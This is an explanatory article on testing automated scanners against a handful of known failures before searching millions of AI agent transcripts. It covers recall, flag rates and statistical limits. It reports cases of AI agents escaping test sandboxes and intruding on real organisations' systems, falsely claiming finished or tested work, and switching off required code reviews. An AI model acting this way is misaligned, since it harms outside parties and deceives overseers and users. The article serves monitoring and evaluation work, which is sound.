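# Calibrating automated screening on a few known failures before scanning large sets of AI outputs

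## The problem of finding rare failures in large collections of AI output

Calibrating automated screening on known failures is a method for finding rare misbehaviour in a large collection of AI output. A developer or an outside tester gathers the few confirmed bad cases, tries several automated scanners on them, chooses one that catches those cases at a tolerable rate of false alarms, and runs it over the rest of the collection. How well this works depends on how closely the confirmed cases resemble the undiscovered ones, and on how many false alarms the reviewers have time to read.

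### Transcripts, and why nobody reads them all

A transcript is the record of one AI run or conversation. Many of the longest come from agents, which are language models that work through a task on their own with tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent's transcript typically contains the task instruction, the model's comments, its tool calls and the tools' output, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) also lists the model's written reasoning, if the developer keeps it, and details such as timestamps and error codes. The corpus is the whole collection of transcripts to be searched.

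Test scores leave out most of what these records contain. The AI Security Institute ran agents based on nine models through 71 hacking exercises. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off the model provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. A pass rate counts such attempts as unsolved tasks, even though they may not measure skill. Cheating can inflate the score, because a run that reached the answer illegitimately can count as a success. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes AI-assisted tools it has built to find cheating in its own evaluations.

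Rare failures are hard to find in large collections of AI output because there is so much to read. The AI Security Institute's exercise produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them as long as a novel. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) cite evaluation runs that need between 100 million and 1 billion tokens (word fragments) per task, and consider manual review infeasible at that size. Developers hold far more transcripts. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, searched roughly 481 million in a single investigation. Even at ten minutes per transcript, one person working full-time would need about 83 years to read one million.

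### From one failure to a search

A failure here means a transcript that shows the unwanted behaviour under a written definition. People often start searching for failures after one comes to light. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began to review its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, the company identified six in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had detected the intrusions.

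The reason for such a search is that the cause of one failure, such as a faulty test environment or a habit picked up in training, may also have affected other runs. Four of Anthropic's six runs were attempts at the same exercise, and in all four the AI attacked the same company.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. The review may have missed some failures, so the true rate could be higher. Anthropic separately estimated that in about 0.025% of Claude Mythos 5's training episodes, or 1 in 4,000, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the ground that its surroundings were simulated. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs of its internal coding agents over five months and received about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by OpenAI's own staff.

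### Kinds of scanner

A scanner is any automated procedure that flags transcripts for attention.

The simplest screening method is a keyword rule, which flags any transcript that contains a given string of text. To find out how often agents had refused to carry out hacking exercises, Dubois and colleagues searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The rule found a few refusals, but the researchers found others when they read the transcripts themselves. Those refusals contained none of the search terms, because models phrase refusals in many ways and the phrasing changes from one model generation to the next. Keyword rules work better on text that software generates with fixed wording. For example, searching tool outputs for "command not found" reliably finds missing software.

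A trained classifier is a statistical model that has learned from labelled examples to give each text a score. Ready-made classifiers exist for toxicity, sentiment and topic. A team looking for abusive replies might run a toxicity classifier over every message and flag each transcript with a message that scores above a threshold, such as 0.8. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also raises more false alarms.

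An LLM judge is a language model that reads a transcript and assesses it against a rubric, a written definition with decision rules. For the refusal problem, Dubois and colleagues wrote a rubric with four categories, from an earnest attempt at the task to persistent refusal. On 400 transcripts, the judge chose the same category as the researcher 99.0% of the time, but refusal is fairly easy to recognise. Mohl and colleagues built judges to look for subtler problems in the tests themselves and had them grade each transcript from 0 to 3, with 2 as the threshold. One judge, looking for broken tools, flagged only an estimated 17% of the transcripts in which human graders saw that flaw. The researchers suggest that this is because commands fail all the time in these runs, and the judge lacked the knowledge of the test's design needed to tell which failures matter.

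### A worked example

The following example, used throughout, has invented numbers. A developer has 1,000,000 transcripts, including 100 failures that nobody has discovered. The developer also has 12 failures from earlier work that people have confirmed and that are not among the million transcripts. Known failures can come from many sources. At OpenAI, for example, employees had reported some cases through internal channels, and the company says its monitor flagged all of them.

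The developer's scanner catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts. Run over the whole corpus, it sorts the transcripts like this:

| | Failures | Harmless transcripts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner flags | 90 caught | 9,999 false alarms | 10,089 |
| Scanner does not flag | 10 missed | 989,901 correctly passed | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Five measures follow from these cells.

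| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of all failures that the scanner flags | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| False positive rate | share of harmless transcripts that the scanner flags | 9,999 / 999,900 = 1% |
| Precision | share of flagged transcripts that are failures | 90 / 10,089 = 0.9% |
| Base rate | share of the corpus that consists of failures | 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.01% |
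| Flag rate | share of the corpus that the scanner flags | 10,089 / 1,000,000 = 1.01% |

Some authors, Mohl and colleagues among them, call recall "sensitivity" and report "specificity", which is 100% minus the false positive rate.

Recall, the share of failures that are flagged, is easy to confuse with precision, the share of flags that are real failures. This scanner's recall is 90%, but its precision is below 1% because harmless transcripts outnumber failures by almost 10,000 to 1 and the scanner wrongly flags 1% of them. The flag rate determines how long review takes. At ten minutes each, the 10,089 flagged transcripts would keep one reader busy for about ten months. Overall accuracy is not a useful guide here, because the scanner classifies 99.0% of the corpus correctly and a scanner that flagged nothing would classify 99.99% correctly.

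In practice, nobody has the full table. Reading every flagged transcript gives reviewers the top row, and therefore the precision. The 10 missed failures are among 989,911 transcripts that nobody has read. Recall and the base rate both depend on the number of missed failures, so the developer has to estimate them from other evidence, and the 12 known failures are the most readily available evidence.

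The hypothetical scanner is also good by the standard of published results. The single judges that Mohl and colleagues tested had estimated recall of 17% to 93%, depending on the flaw and the model, and false positive rates of 3% to 16%.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

Calibration here means adjusting and choosing a scanner based on its results on cases with known answers. Dubois and colleagues use the word this way for a fix to their refusal judge. When they checked the judge's results, they saw that some models gave up on a task and claimed it was unsolvable, so they "calibrated" the judge by adding that behaviour to the definition of an indirect refusal.

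The same authors also use "calibration" in its statistical sense, which applies to scanners that output a probability. Such a scanner is well calibrated if, for example, about 85% of the transcripts it assigns an 85% chance of being failures are failures. Two common measures of calibration are the expected calibration error, which averages the gap between predicted probability and observed frequency over groups of cases, and the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

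A scanner can do well in one sense and badly in the other. One that gave every transcript in the example a 0.01% chance of being a failure would be perfectly calibrated in the statistical sense but useless for a search, because it would give them all the same score. Another might give probabilities ten times too high and still rank every failure above every harmless transcript, so with a suitable threshold it would find all 100 failures.

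### Misses and gaps in coverage

A failure can go undetected because the scanner misses it in a transcript it checks, or because the scan didn't include the transcript containing it. The second is a problem of coverage.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a large gap of this kind. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on about 133 million exchanges on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on its models, so even accurate classifiers could not have flagged anything in them. The company's review of its security tests also left out a set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access, and staff found a further incident when they later scanned them.

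Suppose the developer in the example forgets to export the transcripts from one server, and 20 of the 100 failures are on it. The scanner catches 72 of the remaining 80 and misses 8. Its recall on the transcripts it scanned is still 90%, but the search has found only 72% of all 100 failures. A better rubric could recover some of the 8 missed failures, but none of the 20 that were never scanned. Testing the scanner on the 12 known failures wouldn't reveal the gap either, because the developer feeds those to the scanner directly. The developer can find such a gap by checking the list of scanned transcripts against an independent record of what was run. The table above assumes that there is no gap.

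### Three aims of a scan

People run scans for different reasons, and the evidence they need differs a great deal.

Some people only want to know whether the corpus contains at least one more failure, and a weak scanner may be enough for that. If it catches each failure with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that it flags at least one of n failures is 1 − (1 − r)^n. With 100 failures in the corpus, a recall of 5% gives a chance of 99.4%. Without independence, the chance can be much lower. For example, if all 100 failures take the same form and the scanner can't detect it, it will flag none of them. Someone must also read the flagged transcripts until they confirm one failure, which settles the question whatever the scanner's recall. With the scanner in the example, a reviewer reading in random order would reach the first real failure after about 111 transcripts on average.

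Finding nothing is harder to interpret. Mohl and colleagues calculated that ruling out a violation rate of 5% or more takes about 75 transcripts with no detected violations if human graders catch 80% of violations, and about 120 if a scanner catches half. At a 5% violation rate, that scanner would detect a violation in 2.5% of transcripts, so 120 in a row without a detection would happen only about 5% of the time. These sample sizes suit common failures, but if only 1 in 10,000 transcripts contains a failure, even a reviewer who misses nothing would need a random sample of about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

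Finding nearly all the cases is much more demanding because the developer has to know the recall, which can be measured only on confirmed failures. Mohl and colleagues estimate that this takes about 100 confirmed failures, which would measure a true recall of 85% to within about 8.5 percentage points. If one transcript in ten is a failure, collecting 100 failures means screening about 1,000 transcripts. In the running example, it would mean reading the entire corpus. Mohl and colleagues had trouble reaching 100 even though they picked flagged transcripts for human review at a higher rate than the rest.

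Estimating how common the failures are requires a sample that represents the corpus. The same authors calculate that about 200 transcripts are enough to estimate the rate to within 5 percentage points if the true rate is below 10%. That precision is adequate for a widespread flaw but not for a base rate of 0.01%. The number of flags is not a usable estimate either, because in the example the flag rate is about 100 times the base rate and nearly all the flags are false alarms. Transcripts chosen because they looked suspicious will also overstate the rate unless the analyst corrects for how they were chosen. Mohl and colleagues did this by weighting each reviewed transcript by the number of transcripts it stood for, which is possible only when the team has recorded how it drew the sample.

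## Choosing a scanner with a handful of confirmed failures

The developer in the example needs the 12 known failures for two purposes. They show what the behaviour looks like, which helps in designing a scanner, and they are the only cases on which anyone can check whether the scanner works. A scanner usually catches the cases its designer was looking at, so the developer has to keep some failures out of the design and use them only for the test. The full procedure has nine steps:

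1. Write a definition of the failure, with rules for borderline cases.
2. Have people confirm each known failure against that definition.
3. Divide the known failures by incident into design cases and held-out failures.
4. Draft several candidate scanners, using only the design cases.
5. Run every candidate on a random sample of ordinary transcripts from the corpus.
6. Set the thresholds so that all candidates flag the same share of that sample.
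7. Keep the candidate that catches the most design cases at that flag rate.
8. Test it once on the held-out failures.
9. Freeze it and run it over the corpus.

Some of this is standard advice. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the software developer Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that runs scanners over thousands of transcripts in parallel. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* recommends choosing concrete signals to look for, designing the scanner around them and checking its results against known answers. For rare failures, it matters most to divide the confirmed failures by incident and compare scanners at an equal flag rate.

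### Defining the failure and confirming the cases

Suppose the failures in the example are runs in which an agent told its user it had run the tests when it had not. The definition has to specify whether a run counts if the agent ran half of the tests, or if it made the false claim and corrected it two messages later. Dubois and colleagues advise putting all the criteria for what counts in the rubric and using the rest of the prompt only for procedure and format. Human reviewers and the LLM judge then apply the same definition.

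People then reread each known failure and check it against the written definition, because a case that an employee reported as a failure may not meet it. With 12 cases, one wrong label can change the measured recall by about 8 percentage points. One careful reader is enough for facts that anyone can verify. For matters of judgement, such as whether a reply was harmful, Dubois and colleagues recommend several readers, who ideally don't know the scanner's results.

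A developer who finds 12 cases too few can look for more before designing anything. The same authors suggest starting with a deliberately broad scanner. For example, to find agents that cheated by searching the web for answers, a team could flag every run that used the internet and read those runs. Public collections are another source. *MALT* (2025), from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, contains 10,919 labelled agent transcripts on software and research tasks. METR released it because testers had few public examples with known answers for testing their monitors. Cases from other models and tasks may look different from the developer's own.

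In Inspect Scout, the record of confirmed cases is a list of transcript identifiers, each with the answer the scanner should give. Meridian Labs' *Validation* explains that the tool displays the percentage of cases on which the scanner matches the list, and calls such a list a "rough heuristic" for the effect of changes to the prompt. Like overall accuracy, this percentage can mislead when failures are few, so the developer should separately count how many failures the scanner catches.

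### Dividing the known failures by incident

An incident is a group of failures with a common origin, such as one faulty test environment or one task. Failures from the same incident tend to share details unrelated to the behaviour, such as a file name. If some are used to design the scanner and others to test it, the scanner can pass by matching the file name. Anthropic's four intrusions from a single exercise, for example, would all be used for design or all for testing.

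Suppose the 12 known failures in the example come from six incidents, A to F, with 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 failures respectively. The developer uses A, C, D and E (8 failures) for design and holds out B and F (4 failures).

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how much a careless split between training and test data can inflate a scanner's apparent performance. The study examined false success, in which an agent in a simulated customer-service test tells the customer that it has finished the task, but the database shows that it has not. Advani trained a classifier on the agents' closing messages and measured its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success (0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking). The AUROC was 0.94 when the transcripts were split at random, but 0.83 when no task appeared in both the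 training and test sets. It was 0.67 when the classifier was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

### Drafting the candidates

The candidate scanners should differ in kind as well as in wording. A developer might try a keyword rule, a trained classifier and LLM judges that see different parts of the transcript. Dubois and colleagues list many ways to vary a judge. It can read a long transcript in pieces, because models tend to overlook things in the middle of long texts. It can also read only the tool calls, explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, or receive the intended solution to a task so it can recognise cheating.

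They also recommend making the judge cite the relevant passage, because judges sometimes report things that are not in the transcript. The evidence for this is mixed. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,010 responses to questions, coding tasks and reasoning problems, half of them showing misbehaviour. A follow-up comparison on four models used one prompt that required only a yes or no and another that also required quoted evidence, a category and a severity. False alarms rose with the longer prompt in three of the models. Gemini-2.5-Flash's miss rate fell from 15% to 7%, but its false positive rate rose from 36% to 58%. Because the longer prompt added several requirements at once, the results do not isolate the effect of the quotations, but they are a good reason to test such advice like any other candidate.

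### Comparing candidates at the same flag rate

A scanner can catch more failures just by flagging more transcripts, so candidates are hard to compare by recall unless they all have the same flag rate. The developer sets that rate based on how many transcripts people can read. In the example, it is 1%, or about 10,000 transcripts.

Suppose that three candidates, at the thresholds their designers first guessed, give these results:

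| Candidate | Flag rate at first threshold | Design failures caught at first threshold | Design failures caught at a 1% flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 3.0% | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Judge with a short rubric | 6.0% | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Judge with a detailed rubric | 0.5% | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The judge with the short rubric looks best at the first thresholds, but it would flag 60,000 transcripts, which would take about five years to read. When the thresholds are adjusted so that all three candidates flag 1% of transcripts, it comes last, and the judge with the detailed rubric catches 7 of the 8 confirmed failures. Two scanners with the same flag rate on a given corpus flag the same number of transcripts, so the one that catches more failures must raise fewer false alarms, and they can be compared on recall alone.

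A judge that only answers yes or no has no threshold to adjust, so one solution is to ask it for a score. Advani asked each judge whether the agent had completed the task and how confident the judge was, then combined the two answers into a single scale from 0 to 1. Models often give the same few scores, so there may be no threshold that flags exactly 1% of outputs. The developer can then flag every output above the tied score and a random sample of those tied at it to reach 1%.

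The flag rate is also convenient because nobody has to label anything to measure it. Measuring the false positive rate directly would require a large set of transcripts that people have confirmed as harmless. The two rates are connected by this equation:

flag rate = recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

The first term is the share of the corpus made up of flagged failures, and the second is the share made up of false alarms. For the scanner in the example, the sum is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999 = 0.010089, so the flag rate is 1.01% and the false positive rate is 1%. Rearranging the equation shows why they are so close:

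flag rate − false positive rate = base rate × (recall − false positive rate)

The bracket on the right is at most 1, so the flag rate can exceed the false positive rate by no more than the base rate, which is 0.01 percentage points here.

A random sample of 10,000 transcripts would contain one failure on average. A scanner with a true flag rate of 1% would flag about 100 of these transcripts, give or take 20 by chance, so the sample estimates the rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. In a sample of 1,000, the scanner would flag only about 10, too few to set a threshold with any confidence.

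The approximation also requires the base rate to be small compared with the flag rate. If the developer could read only 200 transcripts and set the flag rate to 0.02%, a scanner that caught 90% of the failures would flag 90 real ones and 110 harmless transcripts. Its false positive rate would be 0.011%, about half its flag rate. The two rates also differ for Advani's classifier because false successes were common in that data. It flagged 10% of transcripts with a recall of 72%, and its false positive rate works out at about 5%.

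The developer should still read some of the flagged transcripts in the sample to learn what triggers false alarms. Any real failure among them is valuable because it comes from the corpus and not from an employee's report. But if the developer rewrites the rubric to avoid those false alarms, the rubric will perform better on the old sample than on the rest of the corpus, so the developer should then draw a new sample and set the thresholds again.

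### One test, then no more changes

Recall on the design cases is too optimistic because the designers wrote the scanner with those cases in front of them, and the developer then picked the best of several candidates. The held-out failures give a fairer estimate, although 4 cases leave a wide margin of error. If the chosen scanner catches 3 of them, the developer reports recall as 3 of 4.

If the scanner catches only 1 of the 4 held-out failures, the developer will want to know why and may rewrite the rubric. That can be the right decision, but those 4 failures have then shaped the rubric, so catching them on the second attempt proves little. The developer needs other held-out failures for a new test, or has to go ahead without one and say so.

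Freezing the scanner means keeping everything that affects its output unchanged: the rubric, the prompt, the threshold, the version of the judge model and how the software splits transcripts. A new judge model needs a new test, even if it is more capable and the prompt stays the same, because different models may respond differently to the same rubric, as Dubois and colleagues warn. In a test by Yang and colleagues that gave models the same yes-or-no prompt, GPT-4o-mini missed 36% of the misbehaviour and wrongly flagged 32% of harmless responses, while DeepSeek-V3 missed 17% and wrongly flagged 41%. A score of 7 out of 10 from one model may correspond to a 5 from another, so the old threshold could produce a very different flag rate. The developer has to reset the threshold on a random sample and run the held-out failures again.

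### Leave-one-incident-out testing

Holding out 4 failures leaves 8 for the design and very few for the test. With so small a set, the developer can test on all 12 by leaving out one incident at a time. The developer first sets incident A aside, designs a scanner from incidents B to F, sets its threshold on the random sample and counts how many of A's failures it catches. The next round leaves out B, and so on. After six rounds, every failure has served once as a test for a scanner designed without its incident. The results might look like this:

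| Incident left out | A | B | C | D | E | F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known failures | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Caught | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Overall recall is 75%, but all the misses come from incidents B and E. The developer should find out what sets those two apart, because other failures in the corpus may share it.

For the real scan, the developer designs one more scanner from all 12 failures. Nobody has tested that scanner, so the 75% estimates how well the design method works on an incident not used in the design. The estimate becomes too optimistic if the developer tries several methods and reports the best score.

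The main practical difficulty is that someone who has studied A's failures cannot then write a rubric as though they had never seen them. The method therefore works best when a program designs the scanner, for example by training a classifier on the cases in each round. Advani ran a similar test with model families, training the classifier on seven and testing it on the eighth. The average AUROC over the eight rounds was 0.91, so the signs of false success carried over between model families much better than from airlines to retail.

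### Automatic prompt optimisation

An LLM judge can also go through such rounds if a program writes the judge's prompt. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a program. It runs a prompt on some cases, and a language model reads the records and explains what went wrong. The program then proposes a revised prompt and tests it. It combines lessons from several attempts with different strengths, rather than building only on the best prompt so far.

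GEPA is attractive for someone with 12 failures because it can learn from very little data. Its developers report that even a few runs can produce a large improvement, whereas reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, often needs thousands. They also report that it outperformed MIPROv2, another leading prompt optimiser, by more than 10%, including a 12% gain in accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems. However, these results measure success at tasks, and a search for rare failures offers far fewer correct answers to learn from.

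Dubois and colleagues mention GEPA as one way to refine a scanner's prompt, and warn in general against fitting a rubric too closely to specific cases. An optimiser could reach perfect recall on the 8 design failures by writing a prompt that flags everything. The developer can prevent this by scoring each prompt at a fixed flag rate on the random sample. The optimiser could also write the file names from the 8 failures into the prompt. Only a test on held-out failures from other incidents would expose this, so the optimiser must never have access to them.

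### A refusal scanner with 400 validation cases

Dubois and colleagues' refusal scanner is an example of calibration when failures are common. After their keyword search missed refusals, they wrote a rubric with four categories and tried it on 10 transcripts, then 20. The judge model sometimes continued the hacking exercise instead of grading it, so they clarified its role in the prompt. For validation, they had one researcher label the transcripts because they considered refusal fairly objective.

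On 400 validation cases, the judge achieved an F1 of 0.998 on the simple question of whether the agent had refused. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. A score of 0.998 here allows for only one wrong answer. If the authors calculated F1 in the usual way, with refusals as the cases to find, at least 200 of the transcripts contained refusals. The result is strong evidence that the judge recognises refusals of the kinds in that set, but it gives much less information about false alarms in a corpus where the failure occurs once in 10,000 transcripts.

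The result is hard to reuse because the paper does not make clear which model passed the test. It names GPT-5 as the scanner model under validation, but the next sentence attributes the scores to Claude Sonnet 4. A result for one model does not carry over to the other.

The authors also refined the definition of an indirect refusal after seeing the validation results, then checked the new version against the same validation set. They report that the change helped with borderline cases, but they had no held-out cases left to confirm it. Like the MALT researchers, they used 25% of their data for validation. They found the size difficult to choose and list the right size for a validation set among the field's open questions.

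### A search of 8,600 coding sessions

In 2026, researchers used a handful of annotated failures to search 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. They looked for overselling, in which an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and monitor evasion, in which it weakens a check on its work without permission, for example by switching off a required code review.

The researchers gave a language model a short description of each behaviour, annotated transcripts that showed it, and finished rubrics for unrelated behaviours. The model drafted a rubric, and people corrected it. They then ran the rubric on 100 random sessions, read cases the judge had marked as severe, and rewrote the rubric where it was wrong. They also compared the judge's answers with their own hand labels for a small set of transcripts.

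After several rounds, the researchers had a second model write the best argument that the behaviour was absent in each severe case, then decide whether to overturn the verdict. They read the disagreements and revised the rubric once more. With Claude Opus 5 as the judge, they found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%.

Most of these checks are for false alarms, which the researchers particularly wanted to avoid in severe cases. They published no figure for the judge's recall. If 2% of sessions contain a severe case, a random sample of 100 will include about two on average, and has a 13% chance of including none. Spot checks on so few cases could not have measured how many the judge missed, so the true rates may well be higher. The researchers found it hard to detect when an agent misled its user by omission, because the judge had to check the entire transcript.

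Their results also show how strongly failures can cluster. Almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion came from one user, possibly because that user's projects had explicit code review rules that agents could break. When testing a new scanner, it would be better to treat that user's cases as a single incident.

### A trained classifier against LLM judges

The researchers in the refusal study and the search of coding sessions settled on an LLM judge. Advani compared judges with simple trained classifiers, and a classifier did far better. The data came from 9,876 customer-service runs by agents from eight model families. The agent failed in 1,730 of the runs, and Advani's program labelled 616 of those as false successes because the closing message contained a phrase such as "has been processed" and no admission of failure. A person checked 200 labels and agreed with 91.5% of them.

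The classifier in the main comparison used the frequencies of words and word pairs, which it combined with decision trees. Advani tested five judge models with several prompts, including one with a checklist and one that gave the judge the full specification of the task. The best judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it read the transcript without the agent's final message. At equal flag rates, Advani found the following:

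| Flag rate | False successes found by the classifier | False successes found by the best judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 6% |
| 10% | 72% | 13% |
| 20% | 89% | 25% |

The judges did badly because they took a confident closing statement as a sign that the agent had finished the task, when such statements are typical of false success. The classifier had learned from labelled cases that this language often accompanies failure. It also took only about 1 millisecond per transcript, against 4 seconds for a judge. Processing a million transcripts one at a time would take the classifier about 20 minutes and the judge 46 days.

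The comparison is less even than the table suggests, because the published recall and precision imply that about 7% of the classifier's test transcripts were false successes, compared with nearly half of the judges'. When half of a sample is failures, flagging 10% of it can find at most a fifth of them, so even a perfect judge would have scored about 20% in the middle row. Reweighting the judge's results to a 7% base rate gives it a recall of roughly 15% at a 10% flag rate, which is still far below the classifier's.

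A developer with 12 known failures could not have trained this classifier. Advani's standard random split uses 70% of the data for training, or about 430 false successes and 5,700 genuine ones. Adapting a classifier from a related area can take fewer cases, but only with some kinds of classifier. Advani took classifiers trained on airline or retail conversations and added labelled cases from the other area. With a simple linear model, the AUROC rose from 0.69 with no added cases to 0.74 with 10 failures and 10 successes, and to 0.83 with 100 of each. With the tree-based version, which had done so well in the main comparison, the AUROC fell from 0.66 with no added cases to 0.57 with 10 of each, and to 0.51 with 50 of each, which is no better than guessing.

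The judges had little help from their prompts, which asked whether the agent had completed the task and gave no examples of false success. The five models were also older than those available in late 2026, and newer ones may do better. Advani's result is therefore a reason to include a low-compute classifier among the candidates when there are enough labels to train one, rather than assume that a judge is the best scanner.

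### Putting known failures in the judge's prompt

Showing a judge some examples is an obvious way to use a few known failures, and Dubois and colleagues recommend including cases that meet the definition as well as cases that do not. Yang and colleagues tested the idea by adding a small number of labelled examples, both harmless and not, to the yes-or-no prompt. The effect depended on the model:

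| Judge model | Misses without examples | Misses with examples | False positive rate without examples | False positive rate with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 18% | 32% | 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15% | 11% | 36% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 22% | 41% | 35% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 30% | 39% | 29% |

For GPT-4o-mini, the examples halved the misses and raised the false positive rate by half. Gemini-2.5-Flash also had fewer misses and more false positives, while DeepSeek-V3 had more misses and fewer false positives. The researchers conclude that changes to the prompt mainly trade one kind of error for the other. That describes three of the four models, but Qwen3-14B had fewer false positives without an increase in misses.

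The averages hide differences between kinds of failure. GPT-4o-mini's miss rate fell from 49% to 19% for open breaches of safety rules or permissions, but only from 18% to 15% for cases in which a model exploited a loophole in its task.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the base rate. If GPT-4o-mini performed the same way on the million transcripts in the example, the examples would help it find 18 more failures but add about 160,000 false alarms, nearly 8,900 for each extra failure. A looser threshold might have found those failures with fewer false alarms, but Yang and colleagues used yes-or-no answers, so their test can't show whether it would.

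A failure that appears in the judge's prompt can no longer serve as a test, so the examples should come only from the design cases. They should also include harmless transcripts that look suspicious, such as one in which an agent reported that the tests passed after actually running them. The developer can then add the judge with examples to the candidates and check whether it catches more failures than the same judge without them when each flags 1% of the random sample. The failures in the prompt don't count towards either judge's recall in this comparison.

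## How much a few known failures show about the miss rate

A scanner that catches all 12 known failures has a measured miss rate of zero. Its true miss rate may be much higher, because a mediocre scanner sometimes catches 12 failures in a row by luck. A standard calculation shows how much higher it could be, provided that the 12 cases were not used to design or choose the scanner, come from separate incidents, and resemble the undiscovered failures.

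### The exact lower limit on recall

Suppose a scanner catches each failure with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all n known failures is then r^n. With 12 failures, a scanner with a recall of 90% has a 28% chance of a perfect score, and one with a recall of 70% has a 1.4% chance. The lower the recall, the harder it is to explain a perfect score as luck. By convention, statisticians stop at a chance of 5%. Solving r^n = 0.05 gives the lower limit:

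lower limit on recall = 0.05^(1/n)

If a scanner catches all 12 known failures, the lower limit on its recall is 78%. This is the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson limit, also called the exact limit because it uses the binomial distribution directly rather than an approximation. The 95% means that over many such tests, at most 5% of the limits would be higher than the scanner's true recall. People often misread it as the probability that this particular scanner's recall is above 78%.

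If the scanner misses one of the 12, the developer needs the chance of catching at least 11, which is r^12 + 12 × r^11 × (1 − r). This equals 5% when r is 66%. A single miss therefore lowers the measured recall by 8 percentage points and the limit by 12. The same calculation for other numbers of known failures gives:

| Known failures in the test | Lower limit if the scanner catches all | Lower limit if it misses one |
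|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47% | 25% |
| 8 | 69% | 53% |
| 12 | 78% | 66% |
| 20 | 86% | 78% |
| 29 | 90% | 85% |
| 50 | 94% | 91% |
| 59 | 95% | 92% |

In the running example, with 100 undiscovered failures, a scanner that catches 12 out of 12 known failures could still miss about 22 of the undiscovered ones, and a scanner that catches 4 out of 4 could miss about 53. When a scanner catches every known failure in a set of more than about 20, its highest plausible miss rate is close to 3 divided by the number of failures in the set. Showing that recall is at least 99% takes 299 known failures without a miss.

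The textbook 95% interval, measured recall ± 1.96 × √(recall × (1 − recall) / n), doesn't work with so few cases. For 12 out of 12, the margin is zero, and for 11 out of 12, the interval runs from 76% to 107%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested such intervals on simulated results with a known true value. Even with 100 cases, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The researchers consider Clopper–Pearson intervals wider than necessary and prefer Wilson's method, an approximation that works better on small samples. Wilson's lower limit for 12 out of 12 is 82%. In a search for dangerous failures, the more cautious Clopper–Pearson limit of 78% seems the better choice, since a developer who overestimates recall may stop looking too soon.

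### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian estimate starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of recall was before the test. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After the test, recall follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + failures caught and 1 + failures missed. If the scanner caught 12 out of 12 failures, the mean is 93%, and recall has a 95% probability of being above 79%. If it caught 11 out of 12, the figures are 86% and 68%. Unlike the exact limit, this method gives probabilities for the scanner's recall itself, but they depend on the prior.

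With 12 cases, the choice of prior makes a large difference:

| Prior | Average estimate after 12 of 12 | Recall is above this with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 93% | 79% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), the Jeffreys prior | 96% | 85% |
| Beta(6, 4), sceptical | 82% | 67% |

The sceptical prior carries about as much weight as ten earlier cases of which the scanner caught six. A developer could justify it by citing the low recall of some judges that Mohl and colleagues tested. Another developer could choose a more favourable prior and report a recall nearly 20 points higher from the same test. Bowyer and colleagues avoid such priors because the choice can be arbitrary. Anyone who uses one should state it and also give the exact limit.

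The Jeffreys prior is a common default that puts more weight on values near 0 and 100%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) uses it to correct an automatic scorer's results for the scorer's own errors. With this prior, a sample with no misses did not count as proof of perfect recall. The correction reduced the measured difference between two test conditions from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points, and the interval around the new figure included zero. The paper concludes that 48 labelled cases per condition were too few for a precise result.

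### Choosing the best of many scanners

The exact limit applies to a single scanner that the developer fixed before the test. Suppose instead that the developer tries 20 candidates on the 12 known failures, that each has a true recall of 70%, and that they make their errors independently. The chance that at least one of them catches all 12 is

1 − (1 − 0.7^12)^20 = 24%

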